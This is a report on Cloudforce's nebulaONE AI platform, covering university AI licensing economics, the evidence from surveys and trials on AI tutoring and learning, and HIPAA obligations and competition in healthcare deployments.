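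OpenAI could benefit from university contracts even if it loses money on them. Many students would use the free version of ChatGPT anyway, so a contract brings in some money for people who might otherwise pay nothing. Some will then want credits. Contracts also get people used to the product. Cal State gave continuity as its second reason for renewing, after data privacy, because students and staff already used the tools in their work and switching would mean starting again. Graduates who have used ChatGPT for four years, plus the extra year that Cal State now offers, may well keep it and pay for it themselves. OpenAI (2025) instead described the original Cal State deal as a way to help build an "AI-ready workforce".

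Cloudforce can't really compete on this kind of pricing. It doesn't own the models, its customers pay Microsoft for computing, and a student who graduates is unlikely to buy a personal subscription to nebulaONE. It could give away its own software, but a company that has just raised $10 million can't do that for long.

### What a gateway still offers

nebulaONE often isn't a substitute for ChatGPT Edu at all. At Cal State Fullerton, the system pays for ChatGPT Edu, so cancelling it locally would save the campus nothing, and TitanGPT has to justify its whole cost by what it adds. From December 2026 the same is largely true of UCLA's business school, which uses nebulaONE on a UC campus.

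The most obvious thing a gateway adds is access to other developers' models. At Case Western Reserve, these have included the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, according to Microsoft. This is useful to researchers who want to compare models, but students can often get a second chatbot without a gateway. UCLA already gives students free access to Google's Gemini, and UC's agreement with OpenAI isn't exclusive.

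Gateways may be easier to justify for advanced models than for basic ones. If UC's basic models are free but the better ones need credits, a department could compare the price of credits with that of the same work on Azure. A gateway lets it pay for a few hundred difficult questions without upgrading anyone's subscription. This would be a smaller business for Cloudforce than supplying every student's everyday chatbot, but it might last longer.

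Privacy is a weaker selling point than it used to be. The University of California's *OpenAI* summarises a 2024 agreement that protected the confidentiality of prompts and answers and committed OpenAI to meeting accessibility standards within a year. Cal State ranked legal and privacy protections as its top reason for choosing OpenAI. nebulaONE still gives a university more control over saved conversations, which will matter to some buyers.

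A gateway also protects a campus against a change of price. UC's fee is fixed for only one year. Colorado's three-year contract is renewable annually, and CU Boulder's *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (2026) says the university system covers the cost for the first year only. Cal State can cancel each year with notice. The option to leave is only useful if a university has an alternative, and by then its staff may have built hundreds of assistants inside ChatGPT. On nebulaONE, the university can replace the model an agent uses without changing the agent. But nebulaONE agents are also hard to move to another platform, as UT Austin's users found.

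Relying on one developer has other risks. Three days before UC announced its agreement, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by failing to secure its models. UC and California's community colleges are discussing expanding their own AI alternatives to save money and avoid security risks, according to LAist's *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). UC is considering this even though ChatGPT Edu now costs it almost nothing.

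British universities have asked for prices that are easier to compare. On 27 October 2026, a sector-wide statement urged AI companies to be more open about costs and governance, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs* (2026). It also asked them to let institutions adapt to new technology without unnecessary disruption or extra fees. Jisc, which buys and runs technology for British universities and colleges, issued the statement as a "call to suppliers", according to Wonkhe's *Jisc explains procuring AI the sensible way* (2026). Jisc had already complained, in an update on an earlier appeal to software companies, that costs were rising and becoming harder to predict.

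Jisc arranged a trial of ChatGPT Edu, Codex and other OpenAI services for several institutions, according to a notice on Stotles, a site that tracks public contracts. Another such site, D3 Tenders, lists the value as $7.56 million before tax, from October 2026 to March 2029, which it describes as a high estimate based on how many institutions might join. That is about $3 million a year, enough for 150,000 people at Colorado's price. But neither notice gives a number of users, so a British university can't tell whether it is being offered Colorado's price or Boise State's.

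## Surveys and experiments on giving students AI

Sharaf's promise of "extraordinary opportunity and equity" depends on free access reaching students who would otherwise go without, on AI helping them learn, and on students and staff wanting it. There is plenty of evidence about what people on campus think of AI, a fair amount about learning, and very little about fairness. None of the surveys and trials below measured what students learned with nebulaONE, so they can only suggest what a campus should expect from it.

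### What people at Cal State think

The largest survey comes from Cal State, which buys ChatGPT Edu for all its campuses. In autumn 2025, researchers at San Diego State University, a Cal State campus, invited every student and employee in the system to take a survey about AI. They received 94,060 responses, according to California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026): 80,626 from students, 6,085 from faculty and 7,349 from other staff. The invitations went to more than 470,000 students and 61,000 employees, according to *CSU's Largest AI Survey in Higher Education*, an article on a jobs site. By those figures, about 17% of students and 22% of employees replied.

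A sample this big almost eliminates random error, but it doesn't correct for bias if people who like AI were more willing to answer. If no one who ignored the survey uses AI regularly, the share of students who do would be 9%, not the reported 53%. The true share is surely much closer to 53%. In NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI*, David Goldberg, one of the survey's designers, called the responses a "pretty good representation" of different fields and demographic groups but acknowledged that nobody knows what the people who didn't respond think.

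The table combines figures from the university's summary and NPR.

| | Students | Faculty | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI regularly | 53% | 59% | 64% |
| Report a positive effect on their learning or work | 64% | 56% | 72% |
| Report a negative effect | 35% | 52% | Not found |
| Doubt that AI benefits education | 65% | 59% | Not found |
| Think people must check AI's answers | 88% | 97% | 94% |
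| Want formal training | About half | About 70% | 82% |

Most students think AI has helped them, but most also doubt that it is good for education. A student may find a chatbot useful for revision and still resent classmates who use it to write their essays. Faculty are the most divided group. In separate survey questions about good and bad effects, majorities reported each. In their classrooms, 18% forbid AI, 22% discourage it, 19% encourage it and 6% require it.

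It is harder to tell whether people want their university to buy AI for them, because the survey had no question about whether they agreed with the OpenAI contract. Ed Clark, Cal State's chief information officer, told NPR that the positive answers show strong support, but a petition against the contract had more than 3,300 signatures by spring 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses*. High use isn't proof of support either, because some students use AI reluctantly. One computer science student felt forced to use it for fear of falling behind in the job market, according to LAist's *Cal State students widely use AI tools, but mistrust results*.

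The survey also covered AI in general, so its results can't be used to judge ChatGPT Edu specifically. About 84% of students used ChatGPT. The vast majority of them used the free version, and only a quarter, or roughly one in five of all students, used the version Cal State pays to provide. Invitations also went to Cal State Fullerton, where students have nebulaONE under the name TitanGPT, but the published summary has no figures for it.

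### What the experiments found

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known warning. It studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics in three groups. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, one group had a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT, another had a tutor version that used teachers' input to give hints, and a control group had only ordinary materials such as textbooks.

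Students with the plain chatbot did better while practising but scored 17% lower than the control group on a later exam without AI. The tutor version largely avoided this loss. The likely reason is that a student who asks for the answer can finish the exercise without doing the reasoning that the exam will test. Her practice marks go up, so she and her teacher have little reason to worry until the exam.

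*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more positive result from Harvard. In autumn 2023, 194 physics students learned some material from an AI tutor and some in active-learning classes, where students work through problems instead of listening to a lecture. The students were in two groups that swapped methods, so the researchers could compare each student's results under both. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor. This is impressive because active learning is a good form of teaching, but the study covered only a few lessons, and the researchers had carefully designed the tutor around research on how people learn.

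*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) complicates the conclusion that AI helps when it comes with restrictions and harms when it doesn't. In the experiment, 334 university students studied a textbook passage for a test, with rewards for good scores. Some also had a GPT-4 tutor, either from the start or only after reading alone for a while.

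Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first. The rewards may explain why unrestricted access did no harm here, because students who want to do well on a test have less reason to let the AI do their thinking.

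All these experiments used models that are now well out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes and probably explain things better, but they are also better at doing a student's homework, so they could help or harm learning more than the older ones did. *StudentBench* (2026) addresses this problem by adding new AI tutors as developers release them. It compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, and found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. However, tutoring for a single test is very different from a semester of college.

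### Two large trials in 2026

The University of Maryland, College Park, which runs nebulaONE as TerpAI, tested a separate tool, the Virtual Study Assistant, before opening that tool to the whole campus. The university's IT division built the assistant (Clark, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026, *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*). It runs on GPT-4o and answers from course materials that the instructor selects. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would have it in autumn 2025, in classes with 2,379 students (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*).

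When Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the sections with the assistant, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the statistical evidence for that drop was weaker. Participation on the course website, which includes quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

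But only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026). If the drop in grades came entirely from their own use, users' grades would have had to fall by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations (the average drop of 0.37 among students with access, divided by 0.15). A fall that large, roughly from the middle of the class to the bottom, isn't credible. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access and never used it.

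Something other than students' chats with the AI must explain most of the drop. Instructors may have changed how they ran their courses once students had the assistant. It could also be partly luck, because with only 30 instructors, the group that received the assistant might have included more hard graders. Provost Jennifer King Rice, who commissioned and co-authored the study, told Palmer that "we don't have clear findings", and the university has held off on a wider release. The trial is decent evidence that a university can't raise grades just by making an AI tool available, though only weak evidence that AI lowers them.

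The best result for AI came a month later, in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The full trial involved 7,200 students in 55 classes. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using their tools immediately and which would wait a term, then compared how far each group's scores had changed from earlier years.

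The researchers measured learning with supervised, in-person exams taken without AI. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when they weighted each student equally and 0.26 when they weighted each class equally. The larger gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who had worked on the Turkish experiment, are among the paper's many co-authors, so the team knew about the earlier warning.

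The true gain could be tiny, because the 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, start at 0.06 for students and 0.02 for classes. Li and colleagues also dropped ten classes' results from the learning analysis because students might have used AI in their exams. This was sensible, since an exam taken with AI doesn't show what the student knows, but it wasn't in the study plan they registered beforehand. With lower bounds this close to zero, the unplanned exclusion could affect the conclusion.

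The main estimate also leaves out two classes where the tools were never fully implemented. In one, the instructor ran out of time to make the answers accurate enough. The researchers got similar results with other statistical methods that include those classes, but a university planning a rollout is likely to see some failures like these.

In a survey of the classes that used AI, 16 times as many students said it had improved their education as said it had made it worse. Students who liked the AI also tended to rate the course more highly. But the trial found no detectable effect on official course evaluations, so the tools may not have made students happier with their courses.

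### Why a good tutor is weak evidence for a chat platform

On a general chat platform, students decide how to use the model. In the successful trials, someone had usually decided in advance what the AI would teach, which materials it would use and when it would withhold an answer. Most of the instructors who worked with Li and colleagues made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning first. Much of the learning may come from that extra work, which a student in a hurry is unlikely to ask for.

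Li and colleagues required instructors to add their own design, such as a homework assistant built around the assignment and the course materials. Merely allowing ChatGPT on a homework assignment didn't qualify. Students in the classes that were waiting their turn could still use ordinary chatbots, so the trial measured the benefit of the instructors' designs beyond that of general access. A campus that only gives students access to nebulaONE provides roughly what the comparison group already had.

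The closest test of a general chatbot in a university course was very small. At UMass Amherst, an economics professor encouraged one section of 29 students to use tools such as ChatGPT, with guidance, and barred another section of 28 from using AI. The students with AI were more engaged and confident, but the researchers found no measurable effect on exam scores. With so few students, the experiment could reliably detect only effects larger than about half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a gain as large as the one Li and colleagues found, or a loss of the same size.

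nebulaONE does let instructors build agents, so a university could use it for the kind of tool that worked. Purtilo's simulated customers at Maryland closely resemble the role-playing exercises that eight classes used in the 19-university trial. But those instructors had a lot of help, including regular video meetings, two in-person workshops, sample instructions and a platform that the researchers developed with Google. Cloudforce trains customers' staff too, which might do some of the same work.

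Students can also switch away from a well-designed tutor. Bastani and colleagues chose which tool each group had during practice, but a TerpAI user who tires of an agent's hints can switch to the default chatbot or open the free version of ChatGPT.

Students often use even a purpose-built tutor mainly to get answers. Liu and colleagues found that 74% of requests to Maryland's assistant sought information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or preparing for tests, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Instructors could choose the materials and a tutoring mode, but this sensible design didn't guarantee that students would use the assistant well. A separate randomised trial in an introductory marketing course, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, also gave students a tutor based on course materials and found no significant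 difference in performance.

### What a vendor's study can show

Nectir, a company that sells AI course assistants, makes more confident claims than these. It advertises that Los Angeles Pacific University, a small online institution, raised its students' grade point average (GPA) by 7.5% "campuswide" after one term. *98% Daily Active Users* (Ghai, 2026), on the company's website, presents this figure alongside a 13% rise in final scores as if both came from one peer-reviewed study, but they come from two studies with different designs.

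The 13% matches the results in *Exploring the Effectiveness of AI Course Assistants on the Student Learning Experience* (Hanshaw, Vance and Brewer, 2024), which describes a randomised trial with 92 students. Of these, 52 had a Nectir assistant that asked them questions and didn't complete their assignments. They averaged 88.3% in their courses and had a GPA of 3.34, compared with 77.9% and 2.77 for the other students. The GPA difference is 0.46 standard deviations, larger than the effect in the 19-university trial.

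The comparison is weak because everyone in a course section was in the same group, and there were only five sections. The students with AI came from two sections of a Bible course and one of psychology, while the comparison group came from one section of each. If grades in the Bible course run higher, or one instructor marks generously, the difference would look like an effect of the assistant. The study treats the 92 students as independent, although anything unusual about a section could affect everyone in it. It also measured course grades, not performance on a common exam without AI.

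A handful of students could account for the gap. The comparison group's scores were far more spread out, with a standard deviation of 25.5 percentage points against 14.7 for the students with AI. If six of its 40 students had stopped working and finished with about 18%, while the rest averaged 88% like the students with AI, the group's average would be 77.8%. That is almost exactly what the researchers found, and the spread of scores would also be about the same. The averages don't show whether this happened, but it is plausible in online courses for working adults.

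The 7.5% comes from a later study of more than 2,000 course enrolments. *How Los Angeles Pacific University Increased Student GPA by 7.5%* (Ghai, 2025) describes the finding more carefully as a correlation. Students who used the assistant at least three times had higher GPAs, even after adjustments for age, gender and ethnicity, but those adjustments don't account for motivation. A student who drops out in the second week has little chance to use the assistant three times and will almost certainly get a bad grade, so regular users would have higher GPAs even if the assistant had no effect.

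None of this shows that the assistant failed. But a company can cite peer-reviewed research on its website and still badly overstate the findings, so a university should ask any vendor, including Cloudforce, who chose the students in a study and how the researchers tested them.

### Who gains from equal access

There is a good fairness argument for universities providing AI. If they don't, students with money can buy better models and others can't. Zach Justus, who directs faculty development at Cal State's Chico campus, told NPR that this means "systematically advantaging students with more financial resources". A master's student at the Long Beach campus said she would struggle to pay for a premium subscription. A university licence removes that cost for students like her, provided it includes the features they would have bought and doesn't cap their use too tightly.

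It is much less clear that these licences have narrowed a gap in practice. California State University reports that regular use of AI differs by no more than five percentage points between racial and ethnic groups, and hardly at all between students whose parents didn't go to college and those whose parents did. But the survey took place months after ChatGPT Edu arrived, and most students were using the free version, so use might have been just as equal without the contract. The summary also gives no breakdown by income, the most important one for a claim about who can pay.

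To test the claim properly, researchers would have to record which students pay for AI, how much they use it and how well they do, by family income, before and after the university provides access. Comparison with a similar campus without a licence would help separate the licence's effect from the general spread of AI. Cal State repeated its survey in 2026, according to EDUCAUSE's *AI in Higher Ed* (2026), but both surveys were taken after the contract began, so they can't show earlier conditions. San Diego State surveyed its students in 2023, which might provide a baseline for that campus.

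Equal access to AI could even widen the grade gap between first-generation students and others. In the Maryland trial, the estimated loss for first-generation students was more than twice the loss for other students. As a hypothetical example, if first-generation students lost 0.4 standard deviations and others lost 0.2, the gap would grow by 0.2 standard deviations. The doubts about that trial also apply to this estimate, so it is a reason for caution rather than a prediction.

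Students may also differ in how much time and guidance they have, and access to an AI tool provides neither. In the marketing course, students without jobs engaged more with the tutor than those with jobs. At Cal State, 53% of first-generation students wanted formal AI training, compared with 45% of other students.

This complicates Sharaf's comparison of Maryland's community college students with London Business School graduates. Both groups may well have the same models, but the strongest evidence that AI improves learning comes from courses where instructors spent time designing and testing tools for their own students. A wealthy business school can probably pay instructors for more of this work than a community college.

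## Healthcare: what the law requires and what one published case shows

Cloudforce plans to spend part of the Series A on its healthcare business. Its main credential in that market is the "HIPAA certification" mentioned in Simplify's January 2026 summary, but the US health department doesn't recognise such certificates. Under HIPAA, hospitals and their suppliers have continuing duties, many of which fall on the hospital when the software runs in the hospital's own cloud account.

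### Before patient data reach an AI service

HIPAA protects health information that can be linked to a patient, such as a scan report with a name on it. A hospital may let an outside company, called a "business associate", handle this information, but the two must first sign a contract that limits what the company can do with it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law, says the company is also directly liable if it misuses the information, fails to secure it or doesn't report a breach.

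Oregon Health & Science University agreed to pay $2.7 million in 2016 after investigators found potential violations, including patient data stored on a cloud server without the required contract, according to *Impact of Cloud-Based Software Service Providers on HIPAA Covered Entities*, a guide from the law firm Ward and Smith.

The hospital must also do a risk analysis, which means working out how someone could expose, corrupt or lose the data. One obvious risk with a chatbot is that a nurse might paste a discharge note into an agent that searches the web. HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers electronic data, also requires the hospital to control who can see patient information and to log activity in the systems that hold it. With good logs, a hospital could discover that an employee had been asking an agent about a neighbour's test results.

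### Who does what in the hospital's own cloud account

Microsoft is a business associate of any hospital that keeps patient data on Azure, even if the data are encrypted and Microsoft has no key, because HHS applies that term to any company that stores patient data for a hospital.

Cloudforce's position is less clear. A company that only sells software isn't a business associate if it has no access to patient information, but it is one if it needs that access to do its work. HHS gives the example of a software company that sees patient data while fixing a fault. If a hospital ran nebulaONE itself and kept Cloudforce's engineers away from the saved conversations, Cloudforce might have no HIPAA duties there. This is probably rare, because Cloudforce also sells continuing support, and an engineer investigating why an agent gives bad answers will often want to read some of them.

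The table shows how the duties would probably divide.

| Duty | Hospital | Microsoft | Cloudforce, if it can see patient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Signs one with each company that handles the data | Needs one before it stores or processes the data | Needs one before its engineers get access |
| Risk analysis | Studies its own setup, including each agent's files and web access | Studies its cloud | Studies its software and support work |
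| Access | Decides who can log in and what each agent can search | Protects the tools that run the cloud | Limits which engineers can get in |
| Activity logs | Turns them on and reads them | Records activity on its own systems | Records what its engineers do |
| Breach | Notifies patients | Notifies the hospital | Notifies the hospital |

HHS wants the hospital and the cloud provider to put in writing who does what. If the hospital agrees to manage a security setting and neglects it, the provider isn't responsible for a failure that was entirely the hospital's fault. Cloudforce presents the private Azure account as a protection for customers, and in many ways it is, but it also creates more ways for the hospital to make mistakes.

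A hospital would also need suitable terms covering Anthropic before staff gave Claude patient data. It should turn off web search on every agent that handles patient information, because those searches fall outside Microsoft's data protection terms.

A hospital would also have good reason to ask Microsoft to turn off human review of flagged prompts. Ordinary medical notes describe overdoses, assaults and self-harm, so software that looks for harmful content might flag them more often than students' essays.

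The University of Maryland hasn't approved TerpAI, its version of nebulaONE, for patient data. But a hospital that configured the same software differently and signed the right contracts might be able to use it with patient data.

### What "HIPAA certification" can mean

Hospitals do not have to certify their compliance with federal security standards, according to HHS's *Are we required to certify our organization's compliance with the standards?* They must evaluate their security periodically and may hire an outside firm to do this, but HHS does not "endorse or otherwise recognize" the certificates that such firms issue. A certificate does not change a hospital's legal duties, and HHS can still find that a certified hospital broke the rules. A certificate also can't replace the contract with a vendor, according to HHS's *Instead of entering into a contract, can business associates self-certify*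 (2002).

Cloudforce therefore most likely paid a private firm to assess it. A competent assessor can check whether the company has trained its staff, limits their access and has a plan for a breach, and the assessor's report may speed up a hospital's legal review. But the assessment's value depends on who did it, when, and which systems it covered, and none of these details turned up.

An assessment can cover less than a buyer expects. Oracle's *HIPAA Assessed Regions and Services* lists parts of its NetSuite business software that independent assessors have checked, but warns that customers will also have access to AI features the assessors haven't checked.

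The problem is worse for nebulaONE because each customer runs its own copy. An assessor who examined Cloudforce's offices and a test version of the software would not know if a hospital later attached 5,000 patient files to an agent and gave every employee access to it. A HIPAA assessment also doesn't test whether an agent's medical answers are right.

Vendors must promise in writing to protect the data, but the current Security Rule doesn't require hospitals to verify that they do, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Under a January 2025 proposal, each vendor would have to give its hospital customers an expert's written analysis of its technical safeguards every 12 months, along with a written certification that the analysis is accurate, according to HHS's summary. The term "HIPAA certification" would then have something like a legal meaning.

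Hospitals may wait a long time for the HIPAA security rule overhaul. Regulators have postponed final action from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, and more than 100 health systems and other care providers joined a letter asking HHS to withdraw it, mainly because of the cost and the short deadlines. A completely new proposal is still possible, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), a post from the EHR Association, the trade group for makers of electronic health records. The HIPAA update that made news in November 2026 is a separate measure that gives patients faster access to their records, Hughes (2026) reported in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*.

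A careful hospital doesn't have to wait for the rule. It can write the yearly analysis into its contract with Cloudforce now.

### One research organisation, five weeks

The most detailed public account of nebulaONE in medicine is a case study Microsoft published in September 2025. The customer is an unnamed academic clinical research organisation with more than 130 faculty and nearly 1,000 support staff. It has completed more than 2,500 trials and research projects and enrolled more than two million patients, so it holds a lot of sensitive data, and a leak could do it serious harm.

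It began with a datathon, an event where people compete to analyse data. Another team at the same medical school hosted it, and Cloudforce co-sponsored it and helped participants build agents. Kamal Cunningham of Cloudforce was impressed that one of the winners, who wasn't a data engineer, "was able to analyze a huge amount of data". But this is one person's result, from an event where the seller's staff were there to help, and the case study doesn't report whether anyone checked her analysis for mistakes.

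Officials at the research organisation then began talking to Cloudforce, which consulted with them, drew up a plan and set up a working system. Microsoft subsidised the work, and the deployment took five weeks. London Business School, which has more than five times as many people, went from pilot to full deployment in two weeks.

Cloudforce may have spent the extra time writing exceptions to the organisation's network rules. Edward Hakin, one of its engineers, described finding where they were needed by using an Azure tool that lists every policy in force and going through the policies with the customer.

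Exceptions like these are normal, and a narrow one that allows a single approved connection may be safe. But each one loosens a rule the organisation made to protect patients, so the risk analysis should include it, with a record of who approved it and why. The case study doesn't mention such a record. Hakin's description also suggests that Cloudforce's engineers had considerable access to the customer's account, at least during installation. If they could also see patient data, Cloudforce needed a business associate contract.

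Microsoft says the organisation was also exploring two other uses: finding patients for clinical trials and writing grant proposals. Their privacy risks are very different, because a search for trial candidates may involve reading thousands of medical records, while a grant proposal rarely needs identifiable patient data.

Recruitment would also be fairly easy to test. Suppose staff have read 1,000 records by hand and found 50 eligible patients. An agent then searches the same records without seeing their answers and suggests 145 patients, including 45 of the 50. With the agent, staff would check 145 records instead of 1,000 but miss five eligible patients. The organisation could then decide whether the time saved justified missing five patients, and check whether the five had something in common, such as notes from a small clinic that uses unusual abbreviations.

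The case study gives no measured effect on research or patients and no count of nebulaONE's users. Everyone it quotes works for Cloudforce. Microsoft, which wrote it, is Cloudforce's partner and earns money from the customer's computing. In a note at the end, Microsoft makes "no warranties" about the contents. The case study is decent evidence that Cloudforce can get nebulaONE running under strict security rules in about a month, but almost no evidence that the platform speeds up research.

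### No hospital by name

Research for this report found no hospital named as a Cloudforce customer. Microsoft wrote that Cloudforce was going on to deploy nebulaONE at "more academic medical centers, hospital systems, and universities", without naming any. The reseller Carahsoft describes Cloudforce's 15 years of work with government, education and commercial organisations but doesn't mention hospitals. Cloudforce's marketplace listing mentions neither hospitals nor HIPAA, which is odd if healthcare is a priority, though the listing may be old.

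Cloudforce's healthcare business is probably still small, because the company readily names its universities but has not named a hospital, even though a well-known one would help it sell to others. It may well have hospital customers that prefer not to appear in publicity. It could also count a university with a medical school as an academic medical centre, even if nebulaONE is not used on any ward.

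### Companies that started in hospitals

Qualified Health, founded in 2023, sells a secure AI platform only to health systems. In March 2026 it raised $125 million, 12.5 times as much as Cloudforce, but in a Series B, a later stage when rounds are usually bigger. SiliconANGLE's *Qualified Health raises $125M to transform how enterprise healthcare systems adopt AI* (2026) reports that the platform has more than 500,000 users and that the company's customers account for about 7% of US hospital revenue.

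The 500,000, like Cloudforce's three million, may include people who never log in. The 7% measures the size of the customers, not their use of the product. Qualified Health hasn't shown that it improves care either. Its chief executive, Justin Norden, said the next milestone includes proving that AI can help lower costs and improve outcomes.

Cloudforce names its customers, including Mercy, Emory Healthcare, Jefferson Health and all eight health institutions of the University of Texas System. UT Austin, which is in the same system, closed its version of nebulaONE three months later.

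Other specialists are well established. Abridge became known for software that turns conversations with patients into medical notes. It has since expanded into insurance claims and nurses' work and is rolling out its platform across Northwestern Medicine in Illinois, according to Pennic (2026), in *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*. Cloudforce's link to a big cloud company isn't unusual in this market. Innovaccer, a healthcare data company, signed a multi-year agreement with Amazon's cloud business to run AI agents in health systems (Pennic (2026), in *Innovaccer and AWS Announce Multi-Year Strategic Collaboration to Scale Agentic AI*).

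Some medical centres build their own tools. The University of Rochester Medical Center, whose health system is a Qualified Health customer, also has an in-house platform that runs generative models on its own premises. URMC's *Hyperion AI* justifies this by describing a "direct conflict" between keeping health data private and uploading them to a cloud. This overstates the legal conflict, since HHS allows cloud services with the right contract and safeguards, but a hospital may reasonably prefer to supervise fewer outside companies.

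### AI inside the patient record

Cloudforce's hardest competition may come from the companies that make hospital record systems. Oracle Health's agent for nurses, for example, can search a patient's record by voice, summarise it and enter observations from the bedside, according to Pennic (2026), in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*. A nurse using a general chatbot would have to copy text out of the record and type the result back in, unless the hospital built and secured a connection between the two. Copying also leaves patient data in the chatbot's saved conversations, which the hospital then has to protect.

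nebulaONE is better suited to work that doesn't depend on the record, such as drafting grant proposals, answering questions about hospital policy or comparing several models for a research project. Cunningham called it "industry agnostic" and said it had taken hold mainly in education. A university that already runs the platform could extend it to its medical school fairly cheaply, and this seems a more promising route for Cloudforce than competing for nurses' and doctors' daily work.

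Microsoft's sales staff may not push hard for Cloudforce in hospitals, because Microsoft can earn money from a hospital's AI without selling it anything from Cloudforce. Epic, a leading maker of record systems, runs predictive models on Nebula, a cloud platform that uses Microsoft's Azure and is unrelated to Cloudforce's nebulaONE. Nebula takes data from the hospital's record, does the calculation and sends the result back, according to *Epic Nebula*, a guide by the consultancy Mindbowser.
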